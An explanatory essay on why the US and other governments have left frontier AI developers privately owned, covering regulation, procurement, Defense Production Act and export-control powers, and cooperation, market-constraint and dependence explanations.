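# Why governments have left frontier AI in private hands

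## The question, and the range between private and state control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software, summarize intelligence reports or look for security flaws without separate engineering for each task. Companies build nearly all of them. The leading frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has several more, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. No state owns any of these companies outright.

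Governments nonetheless talk about the technology as decisive for their security. In a June 2026 directive to the US military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, to be achieved through partnership with industry. Three days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he had credited the American lead to the talent of the country's AI industry and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. Congress treated atomic energy very differently in 1946, when it gave the federal government ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it.

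At least one developer was asking for a power that the government had not taken, which makes the puzzle odder. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models. Axios counted no new laws in the eleven weeks since his first appeal for oversight. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, saw a commercial motive in the plan and called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

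### What the companies hold

Private control means that a company, not a state, owns the model and decides how it is built, released and used. Much of that control depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The company also has compute (the specialised chips and data centres for training and running models), some of it rented from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. It employs the researchers who know how to make the next model, writes the terms of use, and has release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available.

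The newsletter writer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, compares the three or four leading developers to heavy industry, because they control land, buildings, gas turbines and grid capacity as well as computers. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, puts more weight on the fact that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He argues that states still regulate markets and control strategic inputs, above all advanced chips, but that neither side's power includes the other's.

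### Five things a state can control without owning the firm

Nationalization means that a state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Soft nationalization means that state control grows through contracts, rules, testing and vetoes while ownership stays private. The line between the two is fairly sharp because it depends on ownership. It is much less clear where soft nationalization begins, because every regulated industry is under some state control.

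A reply to comments on the essay *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum, with questions of custody, access and release arising long before it. It helps to distinguish five powers.

*Visibility* means that the government knows what the companies are building. In 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to order developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Voluntary agreements still provide some visibility. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology examine their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every frontier developer,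 according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing. A Commerce Department web page announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to voluntary evaluation, but the page disappeared soon after it was published, as The Cairo Review notes.

*Custody* is physical possession of the weights and responsibility for guarding them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies may help through shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support, while the company keeps the weights. Custody means little once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do.

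*Access* is the state's ability to use the model itself, early and dependably. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Some accounts call this arrangement compulsory, but the text of the order does not. Early access has limited value for an army if the supplier can later switch the system off. Agencies must therefore make sure that no commercial entity can disable the systems they rely on, according to the White House fact sheet on the June directive, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

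*Release* is the power the companies had exercised most freely. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told the network that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials were making requests that companies felt unable to refuse.

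*Permitted uses* are what customers, including armies, may do with a model. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons led to its confrontation with the Pentagon in early 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report by Fried, argues that a supplier who can suspend service based on its own reading of a contract gains operational authority that normally belongs to elected leaders and commanders. But suppliers of many products set conditions of sale, and the government can buy elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends on how many comparable suppliers there are.

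A state can have one of these powers without the others. A drug regulator decides whether a drug can be released, but it doesn't own the factory that makes it. An air force has full access to an aircraft whose designs belong to the manufacturer.

### Where the usual instruments fall

The table shows which of the five powers a government normally gets from each of the usual instruments for dealing with private firms. A determined government can write a contract or share agreement that gives it more.

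| Instrument | Visibility | Custody | Access | Release | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Yes, through compulsory reporting | Security standards only | For testing | Only with a licensing or shutdown power | Yes, for all users |
| Procurement conditions | What a customer can demand | At most, copies on government networks | Yes | No | For the government's own use |
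| Priority orders | Little | No | Yes, ahead of other customers | No | Unsettled |
| Minority shareholding | What shareholders learn | No | No | Only with special voting rights | Only with special voting rights |
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows are ordered by ownership, but control does not rise steadily with it. A passive minority stake, which Washington could acquire by buying shares, gives a government less say over a model than an ordinary statute can. Two bills before Congress in November 2026 show how far a statute could go.

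The first, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to hand covered models to the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days, after which deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could deploy the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying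 an emergency order. Either bill would give the state part of the authority over release while leaving the companies in private ownership.

Under full ownership, the state would get the weights, buildings and contracts but not the staff, a gap the table does not show. If enough researchers resigned, the government would have paid a great deal for a model that was losing value, with no one able to build the next one. For this sort of reason, the Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control in stages, with outright seizure as an option in a crisis.

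### The basic legal tools in the United States

The Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to give priority to contracts for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists its use by recent administrations for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and for domestic minerals and energy. People who discuss a takeover of AI companies often cite the act, but its power to requisition property expired in 1953, when Congress renewed only three of the original seven titles, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Its remaining powers need regular renewal. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it only to 30 September 2026. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse.

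Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Washington has used them mainly on advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but in June 2026 it used an export-control directive to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The government can therefore use export controls to restrict a model's release, though by their terms only its release to foreigners.

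Procurement exclusion is the government's power to stop buying from a company. Its strongest form is a supply-chain-risk designation, which bars or restricts a supplier in federal procurement, especially military procurement, and can require other contractors to stop using it. NSPM-11 adds a milder version. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Exclusion hurts a company most when the government is a large customer, and the government loses access to the product.

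Finally, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government could still nationalize the leading AI companies, but compensating their owners would be very expensive. Regulation can also count as a taking if it goes far enough. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* test, judges consider the economic impact on the owner, the interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. An unsigned web page, *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, suggests that compulsory licensing, caps on computing power or forced sharing of models could prompt such claims if they destroyed the business. Few rules would go that far, so the duty to compensate is a strong reason against seizure but only a weak one against most of the options listed above it in the table.

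### What "allowed" can mean

Asking why governments have allowed private control suggests that somebody weighed the alternatives and chose, which is sometimes true. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out any reading of the order's section on frontier models that would create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order's opening paragraphs give reasons for this decision. Dropping the control on model weights was another such decision.

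Much of the rest looks more like the absence of a decision. The order left agencies to define its central term, "covered frontier model", by 1 August 2026. That deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Spencer Fane, another law firm, complained in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that no regulator was clearly responsible and that there had been no notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which US agencies publish a draft rule and invite objections. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

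Congress had not settled the matter either. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Private control of AI continued, although nobody in that dispute was defending it.

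The word "permit" fits worst where a government has no alternative. European states could not have refused to let OpenAI or Anthropic dominate frontier AI and still had an equivalent of their own. Fried describes them as dependent on models that decisions in Washington or at a handful of companies could make unavailable. It is harder to say how far the United States also lacks an alternative, being able to command the firms but not to replace them. The answer depends more on staff, computing power and money than on law.

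"Allowed" may also exaggerate how free the companies are. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, the US government had already taken much of the authority over releases by the autumn of 2026 while formally disclaiming it. The claim is hard for outsiders to check while the framework is unpublished.

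## Three explanations: cooperation, the market and dependence

Even if Washington now steers many model releases informally, it has not taken ownership of a frontier developer. Three explanations for this recur in the literature. The cooperation explanation is that states leave AI private because the firms already give them the access and influence they want. The market explanation is that states rely on competition and private capital to produce the technology, either because they believe in that approach or because they have no alternative. The dependence explanation is that states lack the staff, computing power and know-how to replace the firms. Hardly any of the writers discussed below set out to explain why governments have not nationalized AI companies. Most were writing about regulation, industrial policy or one particular dispute, so the explanations are partly reconstructed from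 their work.

### Cooperation: the capability without the company

The cooperation explanation has four steps.

1. A government wants particular things from frontier AI, mainly capable models for its agencies and armed forces, early warning of dangers, and some say over who else gets the models.
2. Private firms can supply these things, and they want favours that only a government can grant, such as contracts, power for data centres or leniency in antitrust cases.
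3. Ownership would cost the government a great deal in compensation and management and would add little to what it already gets.
4. A government that weighs the two options therefore settles for contracts and agreements.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the fullest account of the exchange in the second step. They think earlier writers wrongly treated states and technology companies as rivals in a zero-sum contest. They define power as the ability of a state or a firm to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. Each can therefore add to or reduce the other's power, which gives four possible relationships.

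The paper's example of a firm that adds to a state's power is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Chinese agencies and companies have reportedly built its models into hundreds of products and government services, including surveillance systems, and DeepSeek censors subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests to comply with government policy. The paper's example of a state that adds to firms' power is the second Trump administration, which repealed Biden's executive order on AI and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Neither government had to own the developer to get what it wanted.

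These examples show that mutual benefit occurs, but not that it is why governments hold back. Singh and Reuel picked one case to illustrate each relationship, and they admit that they have no measure of how much power either side gained.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) briefly makes a military version of the argument. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so they have to address the fact that companies, not the government, are building it. They reply that the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms, as it did with defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of $200 million. Contractors already make many American weapons systems. Patell and Guest add that rivals may not notice whether a company or the government owns a technology.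 Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A government may therefore gain some prestige and deterrence from a technology it neither owns nor controls.

The historical case for cooperation is stronger than the evidence from AI itself. *America Inc.?* (Weiss 2014) traces the American record of transformative innovation to the "national security state", the agencies, programmes and hybrid arrangements that grew up around permanent defence preparedness. These agencies financed firms, bought their early products and set up bodies that mixed public and private money. IBM learned much of its computing on SAGE, an early-warning radar system for the Defense Department. The software behind Google Earth came out of research supported by In-Q-Tel, a venture fund financed mainly by the CIA.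 Weiss calls this relationship "governed interdependence".

She also describes how the agencies first paid for military research and let civilian products follow. Later they helped firms develop commercial products, which the agencies could then buy off the shelf more cheaply and reliably. This gives the third step of the cooperation explanation an economic basis, because other customers pay much of the cost of development. Dostal (2014), in *America Inc?*, a review of the book, stresses her view that the United States is a "hybrid state" that observers misread as a liberal market economy. If she is right, the United States normally develops advanced technology through private firms working closely with security agencies, and frontier AI is much less unusual than it looks.

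The analogy is imperfect, though. In Weiss's examples, an agency was often an early funder or an important first customer, so it could ask for a lot in return. Frontier developers have raised more than $100 billion, largely from private investors, and sell mostly to businesses and consumers. Losing a $200 million award would be a minor setback but would not threaten their survival.

In the cooperation explanation, private control is a deliberate choice. The government compares owning with contracting, picks contracting, and would presumably reconsider if the firms stopped delivering. This assumes that ownership was a workable option, which critics doubt. A government with no alternative would also sign contracts, praise partnership and accept its supplier's terms. Singh and Reuel concede something close to this among the limitations of their framework. When a company helps a state with surveillance,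 the state gains power at first, but over time it may come to need the technology to govern. The four relationships in their framework capture only the first effect.

Firms can also depend on the state and cooperate because they fear it. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) criticize the Trump administration's idea of taking shares in AI companies. They doubt that a "voluntary" deal could happen on ordinary market terms when the buyer also controls the seller's federal contracts, antitrust exposure and energy approvals. The same doubt applies to voluntary agreements on early access.

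A defender of the cooperation explanation could answer that mutual need is still cooperation, and Weiss's term seems to allow for that. But ownership matters most when the government and the developer disagree, and an explanation that covers only agreement leaves those cases out. jhallard sorts AI laboratories by whether they are at the frontier and whether they are willing to do what the government asks. The cooperation explanation fits a country where several developers are both at the frontier and willing. jhallard assumes that no developer is both, because otherwise the problem he analyses would not arise.

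### The market as a conviction

One version of the market explanation concerns what officials believe. Adam Thierer argued for this version at the free-market think tank R Street, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies and after reports that senior Trump officials were discussing shares or profit-sharing with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which designs, products or firms will turn out best, and that competition reveals this by letting many of them try. A few years ago, the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI firms. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide, under political pressure, which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to accept. Thierer expects that firms would then compete for official favour, new entrants would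 find it harder to displace established ones, and the country would lose ground to its rivals.

His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn had argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. President Carter later brought him in to deal with this problem at the board, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board. The example illustrates regulatory capture well, but the board did not own the firms it regulated, so the example counts against heavy licensing of AI as much as against nationalization.

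Huddleston and DeHaven, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, also point to a conflict of interest. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's shares, and a procurement office may favour a firm in which the government has invested. They compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, and ask what would have happened if Washington had backed an apparent winner of the early internet, such as Yahoo or MySpace.

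Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, offers more evidence for a narrower conclusion, that central bureaucracies do well at catching up with known technology and decentralized systems do better at the frontier. The Soviet Union tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. It had enough scientists, but officials in Moscow directed their work, whereas Californian engineers moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. Japan did better for longer. By 1980 its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, largely because Japanese firms were good at refining known products. The close coordination that helped them do this slowed them down when software began to matter more than hardware.

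If Frey is right, a country that leads in AI has a reason to leave development to competing firms, and a country trying to catch up has less of one. But he distinguishes private development from decentralized development. He warns that a few dominant companies can stifle experimentation much as a ministry can, and he credits American antitrust policy with forcing IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware and breaking up the telephone monopoly AT&T before the commercial internet took off. Frontier AI has three or four leading developers, so his historical argument only partly supports leaving it in private hands. He defends competition, and a government might have to intervene quite aggressively to preserve it.

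Thierer, Huddleston and DeHaven argue for what governments should do, so their argument explains what governments have done only if officials share their belief and act on it. Some officials do talk this way. Vice President Vance warned the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and Thierer quotes David Sacks saying that nationalization "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". In this explanation, governments choose private control on principle. But the three wrote their two think-tank articles because they thought the administration was abandoning that principle.

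### The market as a constraint

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a very different explanation, in which officials' beliefs hardly matter. His 1982 article "The Market as Prison" describes the market as a system of inducements. The political theorist Farrelly (2007) summarizes the reasoning. A government cannot compel people to invest, hire or cut prices, so it has to make these things worth their while. If it doubles the minimum wage and firms respond by dismissing workers and moving capital abroad, the reform fails and the voters who wanted it are worse off. Politicians who foresee this drop the proposal or never make it. Nobody has to lobby them, since investors undermine the policy just by looking after their own money.

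Lindblom had earlier written of "the privileged position of business", the idea that companies get a special hearing because governments need them to perform. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland applies this idea to the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

jhallard, an engineer, describes frontier AI developers that are valued at about 25 times revenue, have no profits yet, and have committed to buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. They can pay for it only if they raise more money later. If the government threatened to take one of them over, investors would mark down its value and perhaps its competitors' value too, since any of them could be next. The company could be in financial trouble before the government had taken anything. A cautious finance minister might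 therefore leave the subject alone, especially where the wider stock market had come to depend on AI spending. jhallard says that the scenario's details are invented, but each step is plausible.

Firms can also threaten to leave. Singh and Reuel suggest that the mere possibility of relocation could deter strict oversight in Singapore, where the technology sector contributed 17.7 percent of output in 2024. Chesterman similarly argues in an earlier essay, Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. He thinks this is rational for small jurisdictions.

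It is debatable how tightly the market constrains large jurisdictions. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if its rules went too far, and the Union adopted its AI Act the following year anyway. Chesterman also notes that Beijing's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their share prices, losses he thinks Washington or Brussels might refuse to accept. The strength of the constraint Lindblom describes therefore depends on how much a government fears such losses.

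Lindblom's argument applies to steel and cars as much as to software, so it cannot by itself explain why a government would take over one strategic technology and leave another private. AI might differ from other strategic technologies in how much private money the government would have to replace from its own budget.

### Rivalry between states

A government may also hold back because it fears another government. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". A state gives up safety oversight because it believes that speed will bring dominance and dominance will bring security. He traces this reasoning through American politics, including a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that never became law. Companies use the argument too. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese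 Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Whether a government gains by dropping a rule depends on how much the rule slowed development, how long the resulting lead lasts, and how much security a lead of that length adds after subtracting the added dangers. If the rule barely slowed development, or the lead vanishes at once, the government has nothing to gain. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails on all three counts. On how long leads last, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. jhallard, using a different measure, put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026. Both figures suggest that leads last for months.

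His evidence on the cost of rules is weaker. Much of it comes from environmental regulation, where literature reviews find that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can encourage cleaner technology. But car makers had years to adapt to emission standards, while a frontier developer with a seven-month lead might lose much of it to a review that takes one or two months.

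Rivalry could still explain why governments have left AI in private hands even if Abiri's criticism is correct, because governments can act on false beliefs. But his criticism affects whether private control counts as a choice. His title suggests a trap, in which each state's deregulation leaves all of them less safe. A state is trapped only if it would gain by deregulating while its rivals held back, and Abiri denies that it would gain even then. If he is right, governments are making a mistake that each could correct alone. If leads last longer or rules are more burdensome than he thinks, governments are constrained, because one that held back alone would be at a disadvantage.

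Rivalry alone also cannot explain private ownership, though it can explain light regulation. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own in a government programme. A state that fears losing an AI race will leave development to companies only if it also believes they will be faster, or knows that it cannot develop the technology itself. Thierer defends the first belief, and the second case is dependence.

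### Governments that praise markets and intervene anyway

Critics of the market explanation point out that the same governments intervene in neighbouring industries. The United States controls chip exports, has used the Defense Production Act for energy and minerals, and passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support domestic chip making. Since 2025 the Trump administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies, by Huddleston and DeHaven's count, including the chip maker Intel. According to R Street, it has also used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government committed to markets on principle, or unable to act against them, would not intervene this much.

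The objection to Lindblom is weaker than it first appears. He would expect subsidies, because a government that cannot order a company to build a chip factory has to pay for one. He also accepted that a government could make up for severe regulation with financial favours. The New York Review of Books, reviewing his *Politics and Markets*, noted that market democracies plan some things and that communist economies had markets in jobs and consumer goods, though not in investment. The important difference was who controlled investment. Export controls are harder to reconcile with his argument, because Washington imposed them even though they cost chip makers sales in a huge market.

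The conviction version is harder to defend, although Frey's distinction between catching up and leading partly answers the objection. Bringing chip production back to the United States means catching up with manufacturing methods that others have already mastered, while building the next frontier model means exploring. An official could consistently subsidize the first and leave the second to competing firms. The same official could not easily justify seeking shares in OpenAI, so the reports of such talks are evidence against the idea that conviction keeps Washington out.

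### Dependence: what a takeover would fail to take

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, gives the most detailed account of dependence. It sets the law aside. jhallard assumes that a government with enough at stake can change any statute it likes, and asks what it would have after doing so.

1. A frontier model ages quickly. A government that forces a company to hand over its current model has something that will no longer be at the frontier within a quarter.
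2. The thing worth owning is therefore the ability to make the next model.
3. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have but cannot fully write down, together with teams that happen to work well and a steady supply of computing power, money and user data.
4. A state can transfer buildings and chips by law. It cannot transfer judgement or make anyone work hard, and the people concerned can leave.
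5. A government that seizes a laboratory may end up with one that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard's comparison with heavy industry fails here. Steelmaking follows a settled process, but staff at a frontier laboratory often cannot say why one training run went very well and another disappointed, and they make large bets under time pressure with little evidence. A few specific people can determine whether a laboratory leads or follows. jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

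Success also makes further success easier. The best models attract customers, whose use of them produces data for training the next ones. Revenue makes it easier to raise money for more computing power. Better coding models speed up the software work that takes up most of a laboratory's time. According to press reports that jhallard cites, staff at xAI were using Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut off their access. A takeover that drove away customers and investors would reverse this process.

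In jhallard's scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to give it access to an existing model, then demands a version without the trained refusals. The company delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign. Leadership spends its time reorganizing, investors grow nervous, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts in exchange for board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff. By the end, the government controls a laboratory that has fallen behind its competitors.

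The evidence that a frontier team would fall apart under a new owner is limited. jhallard's best example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, by early 2026, had still not regained a place alongside the leading American laboratories. This shows that a frontier team is hard to assemble, but not that an existing one would break up under a new owner. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, remains one of the leading developers. A sale that the founders want is very different from a seizure, though, and whether the researchers accept the new owner's purposes probably matters most. Anthropic began when senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety.

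Chesterman writes that the chokepoints of frontier AI (compute, cloud services, model development and deployment) are concentrated in a few companies in a few jurisdictions. In his Just Security essay, he reported that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry had risen from about 20 percent to about 70 percent over two decades. Industry research posts had grown eightfold since 2006, while the number of university faculty had barely risen.

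Governments draw on the same pool of people to regulate AI, so dependence weakens milder forms of control as well as ownership. An agency that cannot examine a model properly has to rely on what the developer tells it. Singh and Reuel give the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method.

### Hiring, buying and coercing

The obvious reply is that states are rich and powerful, and can hire the people, buy the assets or force the firms to comply.

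A public laboratory would struggle to match private pay when hiring, but jhallard also reports that many core researchers are already wealthy and care more about mission, prestige and interesting problems than money. OpenAI drew top researchers as a non-profit, when it could offer them little financial reward. Some people who would resign from a seized laboratory on principle might join a public one whose purpose they believed in.

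Buying works well only for some assets. The government can direct chips and electricity to a favoured laboratory, which can use them immediately. A competitor's algorithms are harder to absorb because they may depend on how its models are built, and the government cannot confiscate skills. jhallard considers money the fastest instrument but rarely the most powerful, because grants and guarantees come with audits and reporting duties that slow the work.

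Coercion gives the state the most options. It can pressure a board into replacing the chief executive. It can also put pressure on staff, many of whom hold visas, and jhallard describes how officials could speed up renewals for compliant firms and delay them for others. California's lack of non-compete agreements lets researchers move between rival laboratories, but those whose right to stay in the country depends on an employer are less free to leave. Washington also keeps its hold over advanced chips, which Chesterman stresses.

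The threat to resign is also weaker if the government takes over the whole industry rather than one company. Staff at a single seized laboratory could move to a competitor, but if the whole industry were taken over, they would have to emigrate, retire or work for the state. jhallard still expects some to leave for foreign laboratories or open-source projects, and even a small loss of that kind could matter when the lead over China is only months long.

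Governments can use most of these instruments to hurt a firm more easily than to replace it. Selective regulation can cripple a laboratory that refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't make cooperative laboratories more capable. A government with several frontier developers can punish one and rely on the rest, so the United States depends on its industry much more than on any single company. Countries with no frontier developer have far less to threaten foreign firms with.

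Dependence therefore explains private control mainly by limiting what governments can do, and it limits the United States only partly. In 2014 academic institutions released most of the notable machine-learning models. By 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Governments could have spent those years building up public laboratories and keeping researchers in them. Their present weakness is partly the result of their own choices, though few officials would have described these as decisions about who controls AI.

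The researchers' leverage may not last, either. jhallard points to the laboratories' efforts to automate their own research and engineering. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can break under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing largely automated work looks more like a defence contractor, which the US government has decades of experience managing. Nobody knows how far automation will go, and the last 50 employees may prove impossible to replace. But if the trend continues, a government could gain control by waiting until researchers could no longer ruin a takeover by leaving. Few governments are good at waiting, however, and jhallard thinks the political incentives all favour acting now.

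## Other explanations, and the evidence that would separate them

Cooperation, the market and dependence all explain why a government that understood the stakes might still leave frontier AI to companies. Other writers doubt parts of this account. The law may have stopped governments that wanted to go further, companies may have talked them out of it, or officials may not have seen in time what the models could do. A more radical objection is that governments are already taking control step by step, which anyone watching only for a change of ownership will miss.

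### Legal obstacles

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills. Youngstown Sheet & Tube and other mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful. That ruling is the main reason a president could not simply announce a takeover of OpenAI. Congress could authorize one, and the owners would then have a claim to compensation. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that the Trump administration has so far bought stakes only in companies that consented.

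A president who wanted control without ownership might turn to the Defense Production Act. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that how far the act goes depends on what the government demands.

1. It can demand priority for its orders over those of other customers, for a product the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and the law is well established.
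2. It can require a company to accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so its limits are largely untested.
3. It might demand a product that the company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safety restrictions. The act does not clearly authorize this, and the regulations by default let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

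A demand that a company drop its usage rules falls between the last two. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, while the company could argue that it doesn't sell an unrestricted model to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. A demand for retraining is harder to defend. Courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes, and if training choices are a form of expression, forced retraining might violate the First Amendment. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one federal magistrate judge refused to order it, but the government was relying on a weaker statute.

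Scholars at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, read the act more narrowly. They argue that earlier presidents used it for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for parts of his AI order. In practice, presidents have used the act more freely. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have subsidized favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill to extend the act's powers for five years beyond their September 2026 expiry date. On 22 October Trump invoked the act again to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least that part of it was evidently still in use.

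Read literally, the act would go further. Without taking over any company, a government could direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises this possibility but says its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

xAI has tried to use the duty to compensate owners against a mere disclosure rule. It challenged a California law on disclosures about AI training data as an uncompensated taking of its trade secrets, but a federal court refused to block the law, because the company had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed, and Lawfare expects other companies to try the same theory against disclosure rules.

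So the law explains much of why no president has seized an AI company, but much less of why the companies kept so much control over releases. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic applied only to foreigners, but because the company could not check nationality at scale, the order in effect shut down two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of a later article by Rozenshtein, describes enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent standard for using it. Congress can also change the law, as it did for atomic energy, so a legal explanation still has to account for why Congress has not done so for AI.

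### Industry influence over officials

One explanation is that the companies have persuaded officials to leave them alone, or that their leaders have become officials. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the clearest example of the second. While running xAI, Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which gave him direct authority over federal procurement, regulatory staffing and technology decisions. He had an obvious commercial interest in how the government treated AI developers.

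Persuasion is harder to trace. Abiri thinks the case for deregulation survives because it suits the people who repeat it. Companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is primed to see competition everywhere. That may be true, but when companies lobby for a policy officials already favour, the result looks the same with or without the lobbying. Good evidence of persuasion would be a proposal that officials supported, then dropped after companies objected.

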